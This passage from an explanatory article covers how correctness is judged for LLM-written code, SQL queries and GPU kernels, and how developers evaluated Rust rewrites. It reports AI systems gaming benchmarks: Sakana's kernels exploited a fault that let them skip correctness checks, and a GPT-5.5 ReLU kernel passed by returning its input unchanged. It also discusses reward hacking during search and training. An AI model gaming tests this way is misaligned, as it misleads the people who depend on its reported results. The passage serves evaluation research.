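In 17 of the 72 cases, the model was right and the label was wrong. In four of these, the contest tests had missed a real counterexample. The other 13 came from problems with several valid answers, where two correct programs needn't be equivalent.

### Results with newer models

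In *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether two short Java methods were equivalent for 85 of 86 pairs (98.8%). Fang and colleagues then built longer programs by chaining pairs, so that each method's output became the next one's input. With ten pairs in a chain, accuracy fell to 72.3%. The model still recognised 98.8% of the non-equivalent chains but only 45.8% of the equivalent ones. It had recognised 97.7% of single equivalent pairs, so if it had judged the ten pairs in each chain independently, it would have recognised about 79% of the equivalent chains. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed a similar decline.

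The high score on single pairs is partly due to how Fang and colleagues chose them. They kept only 159 of the 852 pairs that three human reviewers had judged non-equivalent, those for which two separate methods of generating tests both confirmed the difference. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes the pairs whose differences are hard to find by testing, which matter most to someone whose code has already passed its tests.

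Gheyi and colleagues asked models to judge their 226 faulty Java refactorings, and GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them as faulty. Because every refactoring was faulty, a model that always answered "faulty" would have scored 100%. In 185 cases, the refactored program didn't compile, which a compiler would have reported. Only the other 41 changed the program's behaviour, and the programs averaged 11 lines.

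Models do better when the prompt makes them justify their answers. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 compare pairs of patches (changes to an existing program) without running the code. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8% when the model had to state its premises and trace what each test would do. In one pair, a patch called `format`, which looks like a standard Python function. The model searched the project, found that the project replaces it with a different function of the same name, and correctly concluded that the call would crash.

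Ugare and Chandra call two patches equivalent if they give the same results on the project's tests. A judge that was always right by this definition would still call two patches equivalent when they differ only in ways the tests miss.

### What a verdict can certify

If a model judges two programs "not equivalent" and gives an input on which they supposedly differ, anyone can check the verdict by running both programs on that input, as ProbeGen does. An "equivalent" verdict comes with no such check. Only a proof could certify it, and without one, the strength of the verdict as evidence depends on how often the model overlooks differences in that kind of code.

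Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, built a system around this asymmetry, using Claude Opus 4.6. The model studies both programs and proposes inputs that might make their outputs differ. Two more instances of the model then each predict the output of one program without seeing the other program, so neither can adjust its prediction to match. If the predictions differ, the researchers run the programs to check. If the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the system can return "unclear".

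They tried it on the 1,200 Python pairs in EquiBench. It disagreed with 230 labels, and running the programs proved 216 of those labels wrong. All 216 were in the two categories that depend on contest tests, and none were in the category with only renamed variables. A counterexample can disprove only the label "equivalent", and the two categories have 400 such labels, so more than half of them were wrong. In one of these pairs, both programs add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. One does long division with whole numbers, while the other converts the quotient to text, which rounds it. For the first 16 digits of 10/3, the first program returns 48 and the second returns 50.

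More than half is a surprisingly large share. Xie and colleagues' agents found errors in 4.4% of accepted AtCoder programs. At that rate, fewer than one pair in ten would contain a wrong program. Some of the contest problems in EquiBench may have had weaker tests. Some counterexamples may also use inputs the problem forbids, although Kachroo and colleagues' procedure checks for this.

If the 216 corrections are right, 111 of the 400 pairs of different submissions without renaming were mislabelled, so a perfect judge would agree with at most 289 labels, or 72%. The o3-mini model agreed with 84.2%, or about 337. It must therefore have called at least 48 of the 111 mislabelled pairs equivalent, so it missed at least 43% of the differences that the contest tests had missed. Kachroo and colleagues' own system has no comparable figure, because they didn't run the pairs on which it agreed with the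 label.

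## Generated database queries judged by their results

SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from databases. In the text-to-SQL task, a model receives a question in ordinary language and a description of the database's tables, and writes an SQL query that should return the answer. The query is usually scored by execution accuracy. A grader runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on the same database, and accepts the generated query if the results match. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes this as the dominant method in benchmarks such as Spider, BIRD and WikiSQL.

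### A test suite with one input

A query's input is the whole database, so execution accuracy tests each query on only one input. Even BIRD's financial database, with about 135,000 rows, counts as one. Many rows help in testing simple conditions, because a query that checks each row separately is in effect tested on every row. They help less when a query counts or averages, because thousands of rows then produce a single number to compare.

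Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, give an example from BIRD. The question is about districts where the average income is more than $8,000 but no more than $9,000. Reduced to that condition, the two queries are:

```sql
-- generated
SELECT name FROM district WHERE income > 8000 AND income <= 9000;
-- reference
SELECT name FROM district WHERE income BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000;
```

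Suppose the table contains these rows:

| name | income |
|---|---|
| Northfield | 8110 |
| Eastham | 8900 |
| Westbury | 12541 |

Both queries return Northfield and Eastham. If we add a district with an income of exactly 8000, only the reference query returns it, because BETWEEN includes both ends of the range. The lowest income in BIRD's database is 8110, so the generated query passes. The reference query is the incorrect one, so a more thorough test database that included such a district would have made the grader reject a correct query.

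The grader also needs a rule for when two results match. BIRD's grader compares them as sets, ignoring row order and duplicates. Under this rule, `SELECT city FROM customer` is equivalent to `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customer`, since DISTINCT only removes repeated rows. If duplicates count, the two queries return different results on a table with two customers in Leeds. *UniQL* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that counts duplicates and checks row order when the query specifies it. But even a strict comparison can't reveal a missing DISTINCT unless the data produces duplicate rows. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a generated query that lacked a required DISTINCT but passed because the benchmark database had no duplicate values.

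### Which queries an algorithm can compare

No algorithm can decide equivalence for all SQL queries. This follows from a theorem about first-order logic, the language of statements built from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a statement is true in at least one finite structure. A database is a finite structure, and for any such statement we can write a query that returns a row if the statement is true of the database and nothing otherwise. This query is equivalent to one that never returns a row if and only if no database makes the statement true. An algorithm for query equivalence would therefore decide the question Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable.

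The proof stores a record of a program's run in a database, with one row for the content of each memory cell at each step. We can write a query that returns something only if the record ends with the program halting and no row breaks the program's rules. A database that makes this query return something exists if and only if the program halts.

Conjunctive queries are a simpler kind that only look for rows that exist and match one another, using equality conditions joined by AND. They can't express a condition like "no row breaks the rules", so adding rows to a database never removes an answer. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that equivalence is decidable for conjunctive queries if we compare results as sets. Their method amounts to running each query on a tiny database built from the other.

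For example, take a table that records who follows whom on a social network, and three queries that each return people x:

- A: x follows y
- B: x follows y, and x follows z
- C: x follows y, and y follows z

To build A's database, we treat the letters in A as ordinary names and store one row, "x follows y". B returns x on this database by matching both its y and its z to the stored name y. B's database has two rows, "x follows y" and "x follows z", and A returns x there too. These two tests prove that A and B return the same results on every database. C returns nothing on A's database, so A and C are not equivalent.

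Two tests are enough because B can return x on A's database only by matching each of B's conditions to one of A's. Whenever A returns a person from a real database, the same matching picks out the rows that B needs, so B returns that person too. The test on B's database proves in the same way that A returns every person B returns.

Deciding whether such a matching exists is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case as the queries get longer. Most queries people write are short enough for this not to matter. A bigger limitation is that the method works only when results are compared as sets. If duplicates count, A and B are not equivalent, because someone who follows two people appears twice in A's result and four times in B's.

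Most benchmark queries also count, sort or do arithmetic, so Chandra and Merlin's method doesn't cover them. Tools such as SQLSolver and QED, which *Logos* (2026) uses for comparison, cover more of SQL and try to prove that two queries are equivalent on all databases. Ding, Wang and colleagues explain in *Bound to be Complete* (2026) that such provers can fail to prove that equivalent queries are equivalent, and generally can't produce a counterexample when queries differ. To show that a generated query is wrong, a grader needs a database on which it and the reference query return different results.

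### Many generated databases

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) replaced Spider's single database with many generated ones. Zhong and colleagues first made near misses of each reference query by changing one detail at a time, much as testers make mutants of a program. If the reference selects people aged at least 34 whose names contain "Alice", a near miss might select people over 34, or leave out the condition on names. They made an average of 94 near misses per query.

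They then generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables. Random whole numbers from a range of about 2⁶⁴ would almost never include 34, so they mixed in the query's constants and nearby values. They kept a database only if it separated the reference from a near miss that no previously kept database had separated, which left about 42 databases per query. The 1,000 databases separated more than 99% of the near misses from their references, compared with about 95% for Spider's original databases.

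Zhong and colleagues used the new databases to regrade 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard. The original databases had falsely passed 6.5% of all queries on average, and 9.0% in the worst case. On the hardest questions, the average was 11.0%. These rates would be higher as a share of only the queries that passed. The rates also exclude mistakes in constants, because the graders substituted the reference's constants into each generated query.

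Spider's official score at the time compared the clauses of the generated query and the reference query without running them. It wrongly failed 2.6% of queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case. For example, it rejected a query that used `MAX` to find the latest date, because the reference sorted the dates and took the first.

The content of the databases mattered more than their number. Zhong and colleagues found that testing on one of their random databases would have produced the same verdicts on all 21 systems as testing on the full collection. Random generation can still miss differences that depend on a coincidence. For example, only a database containing a dog of exactly average age can distinguish "dogs younger than average" from "dogs no older than average". Zhong and colleagues never saw a model make a mistake that only such an extreme case would reveal, but they recommended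 checking again later, since researchers would start optimising their models for the new score.

### Searching with a solver

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) calculates a database on which two queries return different results, instead of generating databases at random. It uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and can sometimes prove that none exist. Suppose one query selects every `id` above 1 and another every `id` above 2. SpotIt represents a one-row table by an unknown number x. The first query returns x if x > 1 and the second returns it if x > 2, so the solver looks for an x that meets only one of these conditions and finds x = 2.

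Larger tables give the solver more unknowns, including whether each row meets the query's conditions, so SpotIt starts with one row per table and goes up to five. When the solver finds a database on which the two queries return different results, SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real database program, because the solver's model of SQL isn't exact. These runs confirmed 93–96% of the counterexamples.

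Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to the queries that ten systems had written for BIRD's 1,533 development questions. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The system with the highest execution accuracy, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.3% to 58.8%. They then also ran its queries on the databases where other systems' queries had returned different results from the reference queries. This lowered its accuracy to 57.8% and moved it from first place to fourth. Together, the two checks showed that 207 of its 1,094 passing queries, or 19%, were not equivalent to the reference.

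Most of these 207 queries were probably not the system's mistakes. In a random sample of 50, the researchers attributed 26% of the differences mainly to the generated query and 10% to an ambiguous question. In more than half, the reference was at fault. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries answered the question incorrectly, or about 5% of those that had passed. The other 150 or so are false passes only if the grader is meant to test equivalence to the reference.

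### Wrong reference queries

One BIRD question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The laboratory codes `-` and `+-` both mean that the level is normal. The reference query uses this condition:

```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The reference query should exclude patients whose code is `-` or `+-`, but the database program treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. On BIRD's database, the reference query still returns the same birthday as a generated query that excludes both codes. SpotIt showed that the two queries can return different results, using a single patient whose code was `+-`.

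On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the original test but wrote queries that SpotIt showed were not equivalent to the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the reference wrong in 31 of these cases, the question ambiguous in three and the systems wrong in only two. That all ten systems disagreed with the reference was a good reason to recheck it, although they could have shared a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

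In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. The errors include wrong reference queries, ambiguous questions, and mistakes in the background information given to the model. For instance, one reference query answers a question about grades 1 to 12 with enrolment figures that include kindergarten.

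The researchers then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and regraded 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after the correction were only weakly correlated, at 0.32. A sample of 100 questions is too small to rank systems with similar scores, but a change of 19 points is hard to dismiss. For comparing systems on BIRD, wrong references may well matter more than weak test databases.

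### What a bounded check proves

SpotIt checks equivalence only up to a limit K on the number of rows in each table. Two queries Q₁ and Q₂ are equivalent up to K if

$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D)\quad\text{for every permitted database } D \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows per table}$$

When the solver proves this, the result is much stronger than passing a test because it covers every combination of values in those rows, which no list of test databases could do. But it doesn't cover larger tables. Suppose one query lists cities with more than five customers and another lists cities with more than six. Both return nothing on any table with up to five rows, but if a table has six customers in one city, only the first query returns that city.

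Small limits reveal most differences in practice. SpotIt found few new ones beyond three rows. Ding and colleagues tested a newer checker, SQLution, on 271 non-equivalent pairs of queries from Spider. It limits the number of distinct rows in each table, so even with a limit of one it can separate a query from the same query with DISTINCT, using a table that contains the same row twice. It disproved equivalence for this many pairs:

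| Distinct rows per table | Pairs separated, out of 271 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 191 |
| 2 | 257 |
| 3 | 265 |
| 4 | 269 |

The last two pairs needed a limit of ten, although raising it from four to five had revealed nothing new.

SpotIt's scores also count a query as correct if the check runs out of time or the query uses parts of SQL that SpotIt can't handle. On BIRD, SpotIt could handle at least 93% of each system's passing queries. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, it could handle only about half of the passing queries from OpenAI's GPT-5. Checking with SpotIt lowered GPT-5's accuracy on those questions from 42.2% to 36.3%, and a checker that covered the other half might have lowered it further.

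### Databases that would never occur

A solver can use any values that the database's declared rules permit, including absurd ones. One BIRD question asks for the average of a football team's scores for speed of play. The generated query uses SQL's built-in average, which ignores missing values, while the reference query divides the sum by the number of rows. SpotIt found that the two queries gave different results on a table in which one speed was missing and the other was −2. BIRD's database has no missing speeds, so the difference matters only if future data might include some.

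Tremante and colleagues therefore built SpotIt+, which infers extra rules from the example database, such as "this column is never empty" or "this value lies between 30 and 60". Some of these rules hold only by accident, so a language model removes them or widens their ranges. This reduced 6,264 candidate rules to 1,916. When the solver had to follow the remaining rules, measured accuracy was 6.1 to 8.8 percentage points below execution accuracy, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 points without them, so roughly three in ten of the differences disappeared.

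Inferred rules can also hide real errors. Without the language model's review, SpotIt+ would have required every district's income to lie between 8110 and 12541, as in BIRD's data, and would have missed the faulty BETWEEN. The reviewed rules still don't allow missing speeds, and only someone who knows how the data are collected can tell whether that is right. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user make some of these choices, by comparing results with or without duplicates and under different rules about how tables refer to each other.

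### Execution accuracy as a training reward

Developers also use execution accuracy to train models, by rewarding queries whose results match the reference. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, ran a bounded checker on the queries that earned a reward during 300 steps of such training. The checker found that, on average, 32.8% of these queries were not equivalent to the reference, and this share didn't fall as the model improved. One rewarded query averaged the prices of a customer's individual items instead of the totals of whole orders. The results matched because that customer had only ever bought one item at a time. Some of the other differences may appear only on unrealistic databases, as in SpotIt's results.

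When the checker found a difference, Zhu and Choi reduced the reward from 1 to 0.8 rather than to 0, because the checker itself can fail. This change and penalties for ignoring the background information supplied with a question together raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of a BIRD subset. Correcting the training data had a larger effect. Experts had found errors in 52% of the reference queries they checked. Training on the corrected examples raised the original model's accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points, while training on BIRD's uncorrected examples lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0.

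The final model reached 93.0% and 93.8% on the two versions, about the same as the 92.96% that human experts scored on a different set of BIRD questions. Zhu and Choi measured the model by execution accuracy, comparing query results as sets, so its scores may still include false passes.

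## Generated GPU kernels judged on a few random inputs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads of a program at once. A GPU kernel is a program for such a chip, and usually performs one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Training and running a large language model consists mostly of such steps, so a faster kernel saves money and electricity. But good kernels are hard to write. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that FlashAttention, a kernel that modern language models depend on, appeared five years after the Transformer, the model design it speeds up.

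Companies have language models write GPU kernels that are faster versions of existing programs. As in refactoring, the old program serves as the reference. But a faster kernel almost never produces exactly the same numbers, so the grader has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### KernelBench

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the model receives a program written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and writes a replacement, usually in Nvidia's language CUDA. The grader runs both programs on five random inputs. The numbers in the inputs vary, but their shape (the number of rows and columns) stays the same. The grader then times 100 runs of each program and divides PyTorch's average time by the new program's to get the speed-up. The main score is

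$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

This is the share of the N tasks on which the new program passes all five tests and is more than p times as fast as PyTorch. With p = 1, the best models of early 2025 scored below 20% overall.

Ouyang and colleagues decided to test each kernel on five inputs after running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 crashed, didn't compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so extra inputs of the same kind would have made no difference.

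The Stanford lab that maintains the benchmark has since revised it. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes larger inputs, repairs to faulty tasks and an option to draw test values from other distributions. A port of the revised version, Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, still uses five inputs and 100 timed runs by default. The permitted numerical difference was originally 10⁻², according to *The FM Agent* (2025), and is now 10⁻⁴ for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

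### Rounding and tolerance

Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Near 10¹⁶ this format can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶.

A fast kernel divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums, which changes the order. If the grader required exact equality, it would reject nearly every useful kernel. Graders use a tolerance instead. PyTorch's standard check accepts an output x in place of a reference value y if

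$$|x-y| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|y|$$

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance proportional to the size of y. KernelBench sets both to the same value.

Agreement within a tolerance isn't transitive, so it isn't an equivalence relation. Suppose three programs return 0, 0.008 and 0.016 on the same input, and both allowances are 0.01. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.016, which is too much to pass. An engineer who improves a kernel in many steps and compares each version only with the previous one can end up far from the original without failing a test, so each version has to be compared with the original reference.

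Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, show that the current tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. On one task, each output is a sum of about a million products. A textbook kernel that adds them from left to right fails because its output differs from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the outputs are around 262,000, so the error is only about 0.02%, but this is still twice the limit. When they added the same products with a method that compensates for rounding, the difference fell to about 0.03.

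On another task, the same tolerance hides omitted work. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

KernelBench tests softmax on rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each number by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Each exponential lies between 1 and e, so the sum is at least 393,216, and no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. The tolerance is about 14 times that maximum, so a kernel that fills the output with zeros passes, as does one that skips half of the outputs.

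This also happens by accident. The start-up Wafer describes an AI agent's kernel for matrix multiplication and softmax that used uninitialised memory and produced garbage, but passed with a tolerance of 10⁻³. Its running time of 0.020 milliseconds was suspicious, because the multiplication alone takes about 34 billion operations. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends checking whether a kernel runs faster than the hardware allows. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The check doesn't depend on a tolerance, but it misses a kernel that skips half its work and still takes longer than the hardware minimum.

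### Different inputs find more than additional ones

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, tested 838 generated kernels from three public collections in several ways:

| Test inputs | Kernels that failed, out of 838 |
|---|---|
| 5 random inputs of the usual kind | 177 |
| 32 random inputs of the usual kind | 179 |
| 32 inputs from eight distributions | 289 |
| 32 inputs with extreme or boundary values | 309 |

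These results support Ouyang and colleagues' finding that more inputs of the same kind reveal little, but not their conclusion that five such inputs are enough. Of the 548 kernels that passed the first test, 136 (25%) failed on other 32-bit inputs. One of them computed ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The kernel returned the right output but also overwrote the negative numbers in its input, which the reference does not change. Tests without negative numbers can't detect this difference.

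Li and colleagues allowed any finite numbers as inputs, which the kernels' publishers had never promised to support, so the 25% isn't a rate of serious errors. One kernel differed from the reference only because it adds 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for extremely small values. A further 362 kernels failed only on 16-bit numbers. Nearly all of these didn't run with 16-bit inputs, and no one had established that they should.

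Shapes raise the same question about permitted inputs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes a softmax kernel that is right for rows of 256 numbers and wrong for rows of three. If the kernel will only ever process rows of 256, this doesn't matter, and programmers often fix the size deliberately to gain speed. PyTorch's softmax accepts any length, however, so a user who swaps in the kernel everywhere will get wrong results. (Sarkar's larger claim is doubtful. The paper reports that a conventional check passed all nine of the errors planted in its first set of kernels, but when Li and colleagues reran an enlarged set with ten errors, even five random inputs exposed all ten.)

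### The Sakana case

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels and an evolutionary search repeatedly improves the fastest ones. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't confirm the speed-ups. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. According to Clark's *Import AI 401* (2025), a user found that the system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this within days.

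Li and colleagues later retested 227 kernels that Sakana's published collection had marked as correct. On five random inputs, 95 failed, 71 passed and 61 gave no clear result. Some of the 95 may be only slightly inaccurate, because the retest's tolerance was a hundred times tighter than KernelBench's original one.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49 times. The two averages cover different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how much any one kernel had gained unfairly, but some kernels showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers also published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the input settings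 and starting values and tests the calculations used in training.

### Speed-ups under stricter checks

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) regraded seven models on KernelBench with added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. It also timed PyTorch with TF32 switched on, a mode that makes matrix multiplication much faster by first rounding the numbers more coarsely. Users can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off.

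The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. Most of the fall came from the fairer timing. On sequences of operations, switching on TF32 in PyTorch reduced the model's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. A generated kernel that used TF32 had looked faster than PyTorch because it used less precise arithmetic, which the tolerance allowed.

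The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they alone reduced the speed-up from 1.37× to 1.17×. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the benchmark's shape. The usual test values were all positive or zero, so the kernel passed with a reported speed-up of 374×, but it failed when the inputs were multiplied by −1.

GPT-5.5 solved 98.4% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, even when its kernels had to pass the hidden tests. But the benchmark reports the fastest passing kernel of the five, which favors kernels that skip required computation because they are usually faster.

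### Optimising against the tests

Even if few incorrect kernels pass the tests, choosing the fastest passing kernel can make an incorrect one the most likely choice. Suppose a search produces 1,000 passing kernels, of which 990 do the whole calculation and ten skip most of it. A kernel picked at random has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the fastest is almost certainly one of the ten that skip work.

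Like pass@100, a long search has many chances at a false pass. If a wrong program passes by luck one time in a thousand, a search that tries 1,000 independent wrong programs finds at least one that passes with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Feedback can raise this further, because the system learns which changes bring it closer to passing. Training on test results has a similar effect across many tasks, because it makes whatever passed more likely next time. In all these cases, the code depends on the tests, so the tests are no longer the independent sample that the rule of three requires.

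The false-pass rate doesn't have to rise. If a correct program is easier to find than a wrong one that passes, the search will mostly find correct programs. To learn which kind the search is finding, researchers keep some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Because these are chosen at random, code that wasn't fitted to the visible tests should do about equally well on the hidden ones.

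*SpecBench* (2026) applies the idea to larger programs. Agents build software from a specification and can see tests of its individual features. The benchmark measures how much higher they score on these visible tests than on held-out ones. At the 90th percentile, this gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. That figure describes the worst cases, not the average, and a gap can also come from ordinary mistakes that the visible tests miss. Whatever the cause, a good score on the visible tests is weaker evidence for a large program than for a small one.

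Hidden tests stay useful only while the system gets no feedback from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could change its code to pass them without fixing the fault. The Scaling Intelligence Lab has found that new exploits keep appearing after it blocks the known ones, and it recommends that people read any kernel with an unusually high score.

### Proving kernels equivalent

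Many GPU kernels belong to a restricted class for which equivalence is decidable, at least if we ignore rounding, although Ouyang and colleagues give undecidability as a reason for testing kernels on random inputs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a checker for this class. Volta requires the number of threads, the input sizes, the outcome of every branch and every memory address to be known before the program runs. Each loop then repeats a known number of times, so Volta can treat each thread as a plain list of instructions.

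Volta runs both kernels on symbols such as x₁ and x₂ instead of numbers, which produces a formula for every output. It also looks for data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location that another thread is using and neither waits for the other. (Deleting a waiting instruction, the change that o3-mini missed in EquiBench, can cause such a race.) The result of a race may depend on which thread is faster, so a test can pass many times before it fails. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock, every order of running the threads gives the same formulas, so Volta only has to try one order.

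Volta then decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. One of its examples compares the softmax formula above with the version in FlashAttention, which first subtracts the largest input M:

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} = \frac{e^{x_i-M}}{\sum_j e^{x_j-M}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the right-hand side by e^M gives the left-hand side, so the two are equal for all real numbers. Volta checked the formulas for each of its test cases, including matrix multiplication and attention, in under three minutes. It can't handle kernels that sort numbers or pick the largest few, because their branches depend on the data. A proof for one input size also doesn't cover another.

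The proof also does not account for rounding. If four inputs are all 100, the first version of softmax computes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit number. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while the second version correctly returns 0.25 for each input. Driscoll and colleagues chose real-number arithmetic because a checker that required identical rounding would reject many well-optimised kernels.

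Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the program carries its own proof. They obtained verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single operations. For 14 simple ones, such as ReLU, the proof covers the exact computed result. For the other 86, it establishes that the formula is right but sets no limit on the rounding error. The left-to-right sum that was off by 53.5 and the compensated sum that was off by 0.03 satisfy the same specification. Kernels with this kind of proof therefore still need a numerical test.

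*LARK* (Constantinides and Cheng, 2026) applies proofs to kernels already in use. The system divides a kernel into segments and has a language model write a Lean proof that the whole kernel is equivalent to its PyTorch reference in exact arithmetic. People have to check only the definitions of the individual GPU operations, which they can do once for each programming language. Of ten kernels drawn at random from popular software for running language models, LARK verified nine and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

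*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) proves equivalence for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that GPUs use. The proofs cover a range of basic neural-network kernels and depend on assumptions that the model has to make explicit. This stricter check found faults in generated kernels that had passed both conventional tests and proofs based on real numbers or integers.

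## Whole systems rewritten in another language

A GPU kernel computes a formula that someone can write down. No one has a formula for a large system that customers have used for years, so when developers rewrite it in another language, the old version is usually the most complete description of what the new one must do. In 2026, language models helped to move several well-known systems to Rust, a fast language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. The developers judged the results in different ways:

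| System | What it does | Old language | Main oracle for the Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Messages API | Passes customers' requests to Claude and returns the replies | Python | The Python version, on customers' requests |
| Bun | Runs JavaScript programs | Zig | An existing test suite |
| giflib | Reads and writes GIF images | C | The C version, on fuzzed inputs |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Runs the agents in GitHub's coding assistant | TypeScript | Automated tests |

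### Anthropic's Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own applications reach Claude through the Messages API. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), the API's traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and a Rust version would need far less processor time per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting this code ready for customers took months more, and that the finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

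Anthropic argues that rewriting a live system can be easier than verifying the new code, because users rely on quirks that no test covers and it is hard to define correct behaviour in a way that includes them all. Models usually do best at the opposite kind of task, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as a sudoku or a formal proof.

Foma (2026), an AI agent with its own blog, cites two figures from Anthropic's account in *Same reply, different turn*. In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests. But when Anthropic compared the two versions on real customers' requests, they processed the input in the same way only about a quarter of the time.

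Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of tests and the second is a share of requests. A suite may have one test for a feature that a dozen customers use and one for a feature that everyone uses, but in live traffic a feature counts every time someone uses it. Suppose a suite has 100 tests and the new version fails two of them, one of which covers a field that three-quarters of requests contain. The new version then passes 98% of the tests but can match the old version on at most 25% of requests.

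Small differences also add up within a request. A long conversation with Claude can contain dozens of messages, attached files and results from tools, and the processed input matches only if every part does. If each part matched independently with probability 0.98, a request with 69 parts would match about a quarter of the time:

$$0.98^{69} \approx 0.25$$

Some mismatches would not affect the customer. One version might put two fields in a different order, or leave out an optional setting whose default value means the same thing, and the customer would get an equally good reply. Other mismatches matter more than they seem to, because a model reads every character of its input and an extra space can change the reply. The figure of one quarter therefore measures how often the versions agreed, not how many customers would have had a problem.

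### Why the tests missed so much

Some of the differences came from combinations of features that no test covered. A request can include images, describe tools that Claude may use, or ask for the reply to arrive piece by piece. If an API has 20 optional features that can each be on or off, a suite with one test per feature has 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs of features and more than a million possible combinations. Developers can't test every combination, but with enough customers, many of them will appear in real requests.

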